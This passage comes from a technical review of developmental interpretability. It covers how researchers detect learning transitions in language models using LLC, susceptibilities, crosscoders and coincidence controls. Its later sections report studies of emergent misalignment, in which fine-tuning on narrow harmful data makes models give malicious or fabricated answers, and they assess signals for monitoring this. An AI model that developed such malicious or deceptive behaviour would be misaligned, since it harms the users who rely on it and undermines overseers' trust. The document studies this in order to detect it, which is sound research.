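M combines the later head's query and key weights, and W combines the earlier head's value and output weights. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4, while the scores between multigram and induction heads began to fall.

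The tests are strongest for brackets. Path patching shows that head 1:5 uses the output of the first-layer multigram heads when it closes nested brackets. The researchers believe this is the first nested-bracket circuit found in a transformer trained on ordinary text. The wider claim, that multigram heads in general work as a circuit across layers, rests mostly on the composition scores. A high score means that one head can read from another, but the model may make little use of the connection.

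The researchers ran these tests on one training run. The three other runs also developed multigram heads, and clusters fitted to the first run carried over to them with a few exceptions. The researchers do not report path patching or composition scores for those runs. They also compared heads on code and ordinary text in Pythia-70m, a larger public model. The method picked out that model's only previous-token head and most of its induction heads, which confirms that it can find the known circuit in another model, but this comparison did not test the multigram circuit.

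The extra runs help explain the fall in the whole-model LLC during LM3. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, but Wang and colleagues report that some of theirs had no stage in which the whole-model LLC fell. In every run, though, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. The fall in LM3 may therefore come from these heads ceasing to handle simple sequences, an effect that growth elsewhere in the model may outweigh in some runs.

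### Susceptibilities

The refined LLC still requires a researcher to choose a body of text, and a one-layer model's predictions were an unusual choice. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the choice of text with a calculation that covers every token in a large sample. The idea comes from physics, where a material's susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a weak external field. Here the material is a trained network and the field is a small change in its data.

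Suppose that q is the training data, q′ is some other text, and the mixture is

q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′

The susceptibility of a component C is the rate at which C's average contribution to the loss changes as h increases from zero, divided by the constant nβ from the LLC sampler. Nobody needs to retrain the model or run the sampler on mixed data, because this rate equals a covariance that the ordinary samples already contain. For a single token y after the context x, it is

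χ = −Cov( φ_C , ℓ_xy − L )

The sampler makes many small changes to the weights. For each change, L is the overall loss, φ_C is the rise in L when only the weights in C have changed, and ℓ_xy is the loss on the chosen token. The covariance is positive if the token's loss tends to rise more than L when changes to C raise L.

As an example, suppose there are two equally likely disturbances of a head, which raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3.

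| Token | Change in its loss, first disturbance | Change in its loss, second disturbance | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.02 |

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as "expression", where the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one as "suppression", where the head works against it. Tokens A and C fit this reading, but token B has a positive susceptibility even though the head has no effect on it. The formula subtracts the overall loss, so it compares each token with the average one. They also standardise the values for each head before analysing them, which again sets zero at the average. A positive susceptibility is therefore weaker evidence that the head works against a token than the word "suppression" implies.

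Each token then has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers put these in a table with a row per token and a column per head, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. They call this structural inference. They analysed the two layers separately, and the leading component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first and 99% in the second. In this component the susceptibilities of all the heads rise and fall together, so it mostly orders tokens by whether the whole network expresses or suppresses them. Part of it may only reflect how easily a token's loss is disturbed.

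The second component matched the known circuit. According to the summary in *Embryology of a Language Model*, in all four training seeds it loaded most on the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and on the two induction heads in the second. The calculation used no induction score, so this is a good check that the method can recover a real mechanism. But the component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and it was easier to recognise because researchers already knew which heads to expect.

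### A map of tokens

*Embryology of a Language Model* uses a map to follow the same susceptibilities through training. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, including code, legal opinions and emails, giving 260,000 points with 16 coordinates each. They plotted these with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points together. They coloured each token by its type, such as the start of a word, a number, an induction pattern or a spacing token (a space, tab or line break), but UMAP did not use the colours.

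They drew the map at four checkpoints, chosen to fall near the ends of known stages.

| Step | Stage | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | End of LM1 | Long and thin, with the token types mixed together |
| 9,000 | Around the end of LM3 | Still mostly mixed, but a group of spacing tokens has separated |
| 17,500 | Around the end of LM4 | Thicker, with induction patterns along one side and word endings along the other |
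| 49,900 | End of training | Types in clear bands, with a "spacing fin" protruding from the body |

The thickening again corresponds to the induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%. Prefix-matching scores had also shown the induction heads forming during this period, so the map is consistent with an established measure of an already known mechanism.

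The researchers then looked at the next largest change, which was in the spacing tokens. Near the start of training, these were spread along the whole length of the map. From about step 1,000, their average susceptibilities fell and they began to move towards one end. The tokens that had separated by step 9,000 were mostly spaces that followed other spaces. This group later rejoined the main body and became the fin. Spaces farther out along the fin have, on average, more spaces before them, and some near its edge follow hundreds. The researchers propose that the model develops a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

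The researchers acknowledge that they have no complete explanation of how the fin would work. Unlike the multigram circuit, it has not been confirmed by an independent method. They also plotted each head's average susceptibility against the number of preceding spaces, and it changed steadily as the run of spaces grew longer. This supports the ordering in the map without relying on UMAP, but the plot uses the same susceptibilities as the map.

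Counting might explain that ordering, but there are simpler possible explanations. A space is easier to predict after forty other spaces than after a word, so the fin might sort spaces by predictability. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities barely correlate with loss across all tokens, but the two could still be related among spaces. A run of spaces is also a repeated sequence, so induction heads might respond to it, although the definition of an induction pattern used for the colours excludes spaces. Checking whether the model predicts the end of a run at the right length, for example in indented code, would test counting more directly.

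Wang and colleagues had earlier found that head 0:0, at step 8,500, spread its attention over all the preceding single spaces in the text, and they noted that it "appears to initially become a 'space head'". By the end of training it had largely stopped doing this. The observation may be relevant because step 8,500 is close to the checkpoint at which the group of spacing tokens had separated. Ablating the head and computing the map again would show whether the head and the separation are connected.

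### The risk of reading shapes into a map

UMAP has to distort the data to draw 16 dimensions in two or three. It does not reliably preserve distances between far-apart points, and it tends to spread points evenly even where the data are concentrated. Its settings can also create false clusters. The most important setting is the number of neighbours it considers for each point, and if this is too low, a continuous cloud can break into separate clusters.

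In *Embryology of a Language Model*, the researchers varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 (the published maps use 45) and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack neighbouring points. The group of spacing tokens at step 9,000 remained separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125.

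The fin did not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance. Its tokens formed a dense cluster there instead, so whatever distinguishes the fin must lie mostly in the remaining 1.6%. A small share of variance can still matter, as the induction circuit shows, but the fin's size on the map doesn't indicate how important it is in the model.

Comparing training runs gives a separate check, since a distortion caused by one set of points should vary between runs. All four seeds ended with a spacing fin, and the token types occupied similar regions in each. In seeds 1 and 2, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the body and later rejoined it, but this did not happen in seeds 3 and 4, and the researchers did not investigate why. The fin therefore reproduces better than the break at step 9,000 that first drew attention to it, so that break should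 not count as a general stage of development.

The tokenizer may also contribute. It leaves many spaces as separate tokens, so runs of spaces are common in the data. The researchers expect that a different tokenizer could produce different structures.

### Changes behind a fixed policy

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) also applies susceptibilities to reinforcement learning. There is no body of text to shift in this setting, so the researchers shifted the agent's starting situations instead. The agent is a mouse that searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns more for a shorter path. In the main example, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The researchers measured how each of the network's six components responded when one starting situation became slightly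 more common, using regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of the loss.

Earlier work on the same environment had divided training into phases using the LLC and the regret, and the susceptibilities added detail about what happened within those phases. During the first two phases, susceptibilities were sizeable only in situations where the cheese was to the left of the mouse, above it, or both. As the third phase began, situations with the cheese in other directions also developed sizeable susceptibilities, and these situations formed two clusters.

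In the last phase, the agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, was already close to optimal and hardly changed. Unexpectedly, the two clusters still merged, and in the plots the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about ten or more over the phase. Several measures of complexity fell together. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the network kept reorganising and simplifying its weights after its behaviour had settled. A detector that compares outputs, such as the distance between output distributions, would have shown almost no change.

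This resembles stages LR3 and LR4 of the small regression model, in which the LLC fell sharply while the loss barely improved. But the measures agree partly by construction, because the susceptibility is approximately the rate at which a component's refined LLC changes with the data. Both should shrink when the whole landscape around the weights becomes flatter.

The researchers therefore used other tests to check what susceptibilities had flagged. One was activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. On average, the agents were harder to push away from the flagged directions than from others. The researchers also changed the training distribution and report that the situations flagged in the first phase helped cause the move from the second phase to the third. These tests support the claim that the flagged directions have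 a special role, but they are less direct evidence for the reorganisation in the final phase. All of the results come from small agents in one simple environment.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Crosscoders address the same problem using a model's activations. Researchers have long used sparse dictionaries to break activations into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint gives lists of features that are hard to match up, so a crosscoder learns one list for all the checkpoints.

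1. For the same token in the same text, the researchers collect the activations a_c from every checkpoint c.
2. An encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which should be zero.
3. For each checkpoint, a separate decoder tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared list. Feature i has its own decoder vector d_i,c at each checkpoint.
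4. Training minimises the errors plus a penalty that encourages few active features:

 Σ_c ‖a_c − Σ_i f_i · d_i,c‖² + μ · Σ_i f_i · Σ_c ‖d_i,c‖

The length of d_i,c shows how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c. If the lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, the feature began to form between the second and third.

This basic form of the penalty can make features seem to appear later than they do. For a feature with strength f = 1 and true length s, the best decoder length is s − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.4, the decoder length stays at zero until the true length exceeds 0.2, so a feature that grew steadily from 0 to 1 would seem to start a fifth of the way through its growth.

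*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) applied crosscoders to checkpoints of Pythia models. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex patterns emerged later. The researchers interpret this as two phases, a statistical phase in which the model learns simple regularities of the data and a feature-learning phase. They also used attribution, which estimates how much a model's score on a task depends on each feature, to connect the growth of particular features with improving performance.

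*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) analyzed only three checkpoints together at a time, chosen because performance and internal representations had changed markedly between them. It introduced a measure that compares a feature's causal effect on a task across the checkpoints, and found features that emerged, persisted or disappeared. Using three checkpoints takes less computation than using a long series, but it is worse for dating when features form and requires knowing beforehand where the large changes are.

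Both studies learned their dictionaries without naming a skill, and named one only when they tested which features mattered for a task. The finding that many features share a starting point is about training as a whole, and does not by itself identify a new mechanism like the multigram circuit.

### No known rate of discovery

None of these works reports how many signals the researchers examined and how many were both interpretable and new. Wang and colleagues classified all 16 heads in their main model but do not say how many other data distributions or possible circuits they tried before the multigram circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* gives the rule for discarding spurious shapes but not the number discarded.

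The published cases don't give a rate of discovery, because their counts measure different things and none separates new structures from familiar ones. The counts are eight of ten stages in Hoogland and colleagues, 22 of 26 directions in Kangaslahti and colleagues, and 5 of 500 components in *Gradient Atoms*.

The cases are not independent either. The staggered induction heads, the multigram circuit and the spacing fin all come from one kind of two-layer model with about three million weights, and the research organisation Timaeus produced all three findings as well as the reinforcement-learning study. Its success may depend on how much its researchers already knew about that model. Estimating the success rate would require a list of every plateau, cluster or protrusion, made before anyone tried to interpret them and including those that were never explained, because a paper reporting one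 new structure can look the same whether researchers examined two candidates or two hundred.

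## Testing boundaries found without a skill, and combining the two approaches

Even if researchers listed every plateau and cluster before interpreting any of them, some would still line up with a known change by chance. How often this happens depends on the number of boundaries, the tolerance for counting a match, and the number of scores the researchers try. They can calculate this rate before they look at any results.

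### How often boundaries match by accident

Hoogland and colleagues drew boundaries from their language model's LLC curve at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, in a run of 50,000 steps. Suppose a researcher follows this run from step 100 and counts a match whenever a score changes within 10% of a boundary, which for the first boundary means between steps 810 and 990. On a log scale every window has the same width, ln(1.1/0.9) ≈ 0.20, and the whole run has a width of ln(50,000/100) ≈ 6.21. The windows do not overlap, so together they cover

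4 × 0.20 / 6.21 ≈ 13%

of the run. If a score has nothing to do with the boundaries and changes once, at a random point on this scale, it matches with a probability of 0.13. With five such scores, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 50%

The number of scores matters much more than the log scale, which makes little difference here. The windows also cover 13% when counted in ordinary steps (6,580 of 49,900).

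| Unrelated scores tried | Chance that at least one matches a boundary | Chance that all four boundaries get a match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 94% | 5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 41% |

One match among five scores is therefore no evidence, but three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A researcher who tries 50 scores and publishes the best match for each boundary has a good chance of matching them all by accident. If a score counts as matching whenever it changes somewhere within a stage, any score that changes during the run will match, because the stages cover the whole run.

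The best match in the language model, at step 900, looks weaker by this standard. The distance from two-token statistics and the effect of removing position information both changed there, but the main text uses about seven kinds of measure for this model. If seven unrelated scores each changed once, two or more of those changes would fall within 10% of some boundary 23% of the time. The two measures are also related, because a model that predicts from the current token alone doesn't need position information, so they are close to a single match.

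Other sciences have a standard method for this problem, called event coincidence analysis. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015), which tests whether floods trigger epidemics, counts the pairs of events that lie closer together than a chosen tolerance and compares this with the count expected from randomly timed events. In the simplest case, the number of coincidences between randomly timed events follows a binomial distribution. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) gives one condition for this, that the events starting each tolerance window lie further apart than the tolerance.

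The method also separates two claims that papers on learning transitions often conflate: that a boundary and a change happen at about the same time, and that the boundary comes first. *CoinCalc* (2016), a software package for this analysis, offers symmetric windows for events with uncertain dates, which are twice as wide as one-sided windows. If the score must change within 10% after the boundary, the chance that at least one of five unrelated scores matches falls from 50% to 27%. A detector meant to give early warning should pass the one-sided test.

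### Controls

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the tolerance and the scores before seeing the boundaries. Research on detecting abrupt changes in time series shows that the tolerance alone can greatly change a method's score. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) defines the usual measures. Precision is the share of reported changes that are real, recall is the share of real changes that the method reports, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. All three require a tolerance. In tests, *Hunter* (2023), a tool that looks for sudden slowdowns in software, had an F1 score of 0.148 with a tolerance of one second and 0.612 with four seconds. Two competing algorithms scored zero until the tolerance reached three seconds. A researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing the results could therefore make the same output look poor or decent.

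Many abilities develop early in training, so real scores do not change at random times. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling the boundaries and leaving the scores in place. The four boundaries divide the run into five stages, which can be reordered while keeping their lengths on the log scale. Reversing the order, for example, puts the boundaries at about steps 294, 588, 769 and 5,556. There are 120 possible orders, so if the true one gives more matches than the other 119, the result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With so few boundaries, this test cannot give a stronger result. A researcher can also replace the boundaries with those from a simpler signal and compare the matches. One such signal is bends in the loss curve, which already show two of the regression model's boundaries.

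Repeating a run with other random seeds can show that a boundary and a score change are both reliable, but linking them requires that they move together. If a boundary always falls near step 8,500 and an unrelated score always changes near step 8,400, every new seed reproduces the coincidence. Coincidence becomes unlikely if the boundary comes earlier in the runs where the score changes earlier. With five seeds, both would occur in exactly the same order by chance once in 120 times. Howe used this kind of evidence for induction, where the alarm and the ability shifted together across 30 runs. The regression runs of Hoogland and colleagues varied so little that they could hardly provide it.

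Blocking one mechanism is a better way to create the variation than changing the learning rate, which can speed up or delay unrelated events together. If a boundary marks the formation of the induction circuit, it should disappear or move when the training text contains no repetition, while boundaries with other causes should stay.

Missed changes and unmatched boundaries matter as much as matches. Suppose a run has five known changes and a detector draws four boundaries, three of which match. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 score 0.67. A detector that draws 40 boundaries and catches all five changes has a recall of 1, but its precision is only 0.125 and its F1 score 0.22. Judged by recall alone, a method that drew a boundary at every checkpoint would score perfectly.

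Precision is harder to interpret for a training run than for software. A detected boundary that matches no known change may be a false alarm, or it may mark an undiscovered mechanism, which is what a skill-agnostic detector is meant to find. Precision measured against known changes is therefore a lower bound. An artificial task with known skills avoids this problem, as does a control run in which the ability cannot form.

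### Shuffled checkpoints in practice

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights on conversations chosen to make them helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts and treated the last-token activations as a cloud of points. Persistent homology describes the cloud's shape by connecting points closer than a given distance, increasing that distance, and recording the values at which loops appear and fill in. The team measured the speed of change as the difference between the records of successive checkpoints.

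The researchers measured what share of the total movement came in the first third of training, then shuffled the order of the checkpoints and measured it again. The share was higher in the true order than in the shuffled average for 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal. With checkpoints every five steps, the speed of movement rose, peaked and decayed, and this pattern repeated over three seeds in three models. In Gemma-3-1B, one of the smaller models, the peak came near step 20 every time.

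The shuffled comparison is solid evidence that the change is concentrated early, but it does not show a transition. Suppose the activations move in one direction and each of six intervals brings 60% as much movement as the one before. The first two intervals then account for 67% of the total movement, compared with about a third after shuffling. Any training process that slows down smoothly passes this test. The rise before the peak is better evidence of a burst, since a smooth slowdown has no rise.

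Malhotra and colleagues computed simpler statistics on the same clouds, such as how far the centre had moved and the average distance between points. These statistics also detected the early burst, but they soon returned to their starting level while the loop measure stayed elevated. Persistent homology may therefore add information about later training, but it was not needed to date the burst.

The burst also did not reveal what the models were learning. The three training goals were almost indistinguishable during it (p = 0.92) and separated mainly towards the end. In the three models without earlier instruction training, refusals of harmful requests stayed at 2–3%, with no clear transition. A finer measure, the distance between successive next-token distributions, showed that the outputs were still changing, and the internal speed peaked no later than this distance did. The internal boundary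 was reproducible, but no named skill explained it.

### From a boundary to a mechanism

The controls can show that a boundary is more than an accident, but naming what changed takes skill-based work. The fullest studies so far follow roughly the same path:

1. A general quantity changes, or behaves differently from what the researchers expected.
2. They inspect what contributes to the change, which may be a set of examples, a layer or an attention head.
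3. They turn their guess into a score that they can compute at every checkpoint.
4. They ablate the component at several checkpoints, or train again with the mechanism suppressed or encouraged.

Work on the multigram circuit covered the first three steps and the ablations, but not retraining. Chen and colleagues started with the fourth step because the break they had to explain in BERT appeared under their attention penalty. The analysis of POLCA's clusters in English text stopped at the second step, with labels for the examples but no score or intervention.

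The third step can be circular. If a researcher designs a score by looking at what changed near a boundary, the score will change there by design, so agreement in that run is not independent evidence. Freezing the score and testing it on new seeds removes this problem, but the researcher still needs to check that the boundary and the score move together. Ablation cannot replace that check because it shows only what the model relies on.

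Researchers also combine the two approaches when they calibrate a detector on a transition they already understand. Hennick and Corlouer tested the loss covariance on four such transitions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned their clustering on addition before they used it on English. Calibration is useful only to the extent that the new transition resembles the old one. For example, a heat-capacity threshold learned from a small model does not directly apply to a larger one whose losses fluctuate by a different amount.

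The sampler used to estimate the LLC also needs calibrating. Hoogland and colleagues searched a grid of settings at the final checkpoints, then tried the chosen settings on some earlier ones. They choose a step size large enough for the estimate to settle within each chain without diverging, and the weakest pull towards the checkpoint that still keeps the sampler from escaping to a better solution. They plot the running estimate against the number of sampling steps, where each of these failures produces a recognisable curve. Without these checks, a researcher could mistake a sampler failure for a stage boundary.

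### How much of a change a named property explains

Even when a skill changes at the same time as a detector registers a large change in a model's outputs, the skill may account for only a small part of that change. The distances that Arnold and colleagues use to compare output distributions can measure this part because they satisfy the data processing inequality, which means that sorting the texts into categories can never increase the distance between two distributions. Dividing the distance between the category frequencies by the distance between the full distributions therefore gives a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of the change that the categories capture.

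Suppose that a model's answers before and after a candidate step differ as follows.

| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and long | 60% | 20% |
| Harmless and short | 30% | 40% |
| Harmful and long | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful and short | 5% | 30% |

With the linear dissimilarity, the distance between the two columns is 0.205. If the researcher records only whether an answer is harmful, the frequency rises from 10% to 40% and the distance is 0.120, or 59% of the total. If the researcher records only whether it is short, the frequency rises from 35% to 70% and the distance is 0.123, or 60%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the harmful answers also tend to be short. Neither percentage shows which property training changed directly.

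In practice, another language model often has to sort the answers, and its mistakes lower the percentage of the change that the property seems to explain. If the model mislabels 10% of the answers at random, the harmful share appears to rise from 18% to 42%, and harmfulness seems to explain only 33% of the change. A low percentage can mean that the property matters little or that the model sorts unreliably. The total change is also harder to estimate for real text than in this example, because nearly every sampled answer is unique.

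Length caused this kind of confusion in a study of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and later risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, returning to the risky data made the model misaligned again. The behaviour score had reflected an effect of length, and the apparent permanence of the improvement was largely an artefact.

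They also compared the misalignment with two signals that need no named skill. One was the size of the gradient. The other was the turning of the adapter, the small set of added weights that the fine-tuning changes. With v for the adapter's weights, it is the cosine of the angle between

v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back. Earlier work had linked a spike in the cosine to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues found a spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the misalignment scores. In later phases, the cosine had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. They saw no clear transition in the gradient either, apart from an isolated spike at about the same step that they consider spurious.

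Random jitter could explain some of the peaks in the turning measure. If the weights only jitter around a fixed point, the two differences share v(t), so their cosine is about +0.5. A peak may therefore mean that the adapter has almost stopped moving. The researchers left out steps with very small movements, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

The negative result also has limitations. The turning curves come from runs with the smallest adapter, but the text compares them with scores from runs with a larger one. The study covers one model and reports no statistical test of the match between the curves and the scores. The result is good evidence that these signals are unreliable markers of misalignment, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated to it.

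### Monitoring a skill of concern

The examples chosen to monitor for a feared ability may be the wrong ones. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment appears mainly in harmful answers to innocent questions. Monitoring only the responses to harmful requests, the obvious choice, would therefore have revealed little.

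Researchers can also track several named traits at once to see which changes first. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or mathematical data, using clean data and two levels of harmful data in each field. Every two steps, another model scored its answers for made-up facts and malice. With harmful medical data, the score for made-up facts rose from step 2, and malice began to appear at steps 14 to 16. Both scores stayed near zero in runs on clean data. The researchers propose using made-up facts as an early warning of malice.

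In their own experiment, that signal gave a false alarm on harmful mathematical data, where the score for made-up facts rose above 60 out of 100 but the malice score stayed below 1. They give the lead time in medicine as 18 to 22 checkpoints, although the onsets they report are only six or seven checkpoints apart. They did six runs, and the slides report no repeats with other seeds and no attempt to stop training when the warning came.

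Tracking an unwanted trait alongside the skill that training is meant to teach can show whether stopping early would avoid the trait and keep most of the skill. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked both during 40-step runs that taught models to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. These results are retrospective, because the last safe checkpoint can be identified only after a later one shows misalignment.

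### What the methods cost

The general detectors vary widely in how much computation they need. A forward pass runs the model once on one input. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as long. The table uses the settings from the published experiments where known, and 1,000 monitored examples for the loss covariance.

| Method | Computation at each checkpoint | What else it needs |
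|---|---|---|
| Loss covariance | 1,000 forward passes | Examples that cover the skills of interest |
| Linear probes | One forward pass per labelled example, shared by all probes | A labelled set for every skill |
| Induction scores | Forward passes on short random sequences | A mechanism that someone has already worked out |
| Distance between outputs | Writing about 415,000 tokens, then scoring them with up to 22 neighbouring checkpoints | A choice of prompts |
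| LLC | About 400,000 forward and backward passes | Calibration of the sampler |
| POLCA | A Hessian eigenvector, then the slope of every token's loss along every direction | Closely spaced checkpoints and names for the clusters |

The figure for output distances comes from 27 prompts with 1,536 texts of ten tokens each. Each text also needs a probability under every other checkpoint that shares a window with the one that produced it, which is up to 22 checkpoints when a window has six on each side. The figure for the LLC comes from 20 chains of 200 steps with 100 sequences per step, which takes roughly 1,200 times as much computation as the loss covariance.

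LLC estimates can take less time. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains for their additional language-model runs and report about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, compared with 200 hours on a single GPU for the main run. Going from 20 chains to one could explain at most a factor of 20 of this roughly 100-fold difference, so the rest must come from the different hardware or other changes.

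The main obstacle to using POLCA on larger models is memory. Each direction has one number per weight, so 50 directions take up about 1.9 gigabytes in the arithmetic network of 9.5 million weights, at four bytes per number. In a model with 7 billion weights, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Finding each direction also requires many Hessian-vector products, and each product takes about as long as computing two gradients over the same data.

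Probes, by contrast, take little compute, and most of the work is labelling examples for every new skill. The study of OLMo-2 1B used 2,368 classifiers, one for each combination of four properties, 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, but each trains quickly on stored activations. The general methods need no labels at the start, but somebody still has to interpret each boundary or cluster later.

Interventions and controls can take more compute than all of these. Ablating a component requires only extra forward passes, but suppressing a mechanism during training takes a full run for each condition, and Howe's forecasts used dozens of runs. This is practical for a model with a few million weights, but researchers can rarely do a second run of a frontier model just to find out whether a boundary reproduces. For frontier models, they would have to rely on smaller models or on repeated fine-tuning runs,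 as Malhotra and colleagues did.

### Do the important changes come suddenly?

This work is most useful if the changes that matter are abrupt. Many developmental interpretability researchers focus on dangerous abilities that appear suddenly, because people have time to notice gradual ones, though they don't claim that every dangerous ability will appear suddenly. Their standard example is the formation of induction heads, when the whole network changed how it used its context within a short stretch of training.

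Sceptics reply that a mechanism can grow continuously, so no step exists at which it comes into being. The restricted loss supports this view, because the addition circuit formed over thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped. The usual answer is that steady growth inside a network can still have a sudden effect on what it does. Suppose a circuit raises the logit of the right answer steadily from 0 to 10, while the logit of the only wrong answer stays at 5. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, and almost half of that increase, from 27% to 73%, happens in the fifth of the time when the logit goes from 4 to 6.

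This example supports both sides. The model's answers change quickly, but the loss on the same answers falls at a nearly constant rate from the beginning, from 5.0 to 1.3 by the time the contribution reaches 4. Whether the change comes without warning depends on what the researcher has been measuring, which is a reason to track losses or logits as well as scores for correct answers.

The recent fine-tuning studies do not settle the matter. Malhotra and colleagues found a brief internal burst but no corresponding abrupt change in refusals. Park and colleagues saw malice rise more gradually than made-up facts. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Cut-offs like these can make a smooth decline look like a jump. Rao and colleagues argue that alignment currently has no continuous, well-calibrated measure,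 which makes it hard to test how sharply alignment changes.

Researchers also disagree about how many transitions a large training run contains. Some expect transitions of all sizes, from the arrival of in-context learning down to changes in how a network packs individual features into its activations, which happen suddenly in toy models. In that case, large transitions should be the easiest to find, and better tools would gradually reveal smaller ones. Alternatively, there may be a few large transitions that simple methods already detect and many tiny ones that no practical method can separate, with little in between. Any ability that matters for safety might then be among the tiny ones.

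The evidence on language models fits many transitions per run better than a few. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the learning times of individual tokens were spread over the whole run, and Michaud and colleagues expect a long tail of rare skills. If there are many transitions, a boundary is more likely to fall near a real one by chance. In a run with 10 real transitions scattered evenly on the log scale between steps 100 and 50,000, a randomly chosen step has a 28% chance of lying within 10% of at least one of them. With 50 transitions, the chance is 81%. A careful search near most boundaries would then find a real mechanism, so finding one does not show that it caused the boundary. The more transitions a run has, the more important it is to block the mechanism and check whether the boundary disappears.
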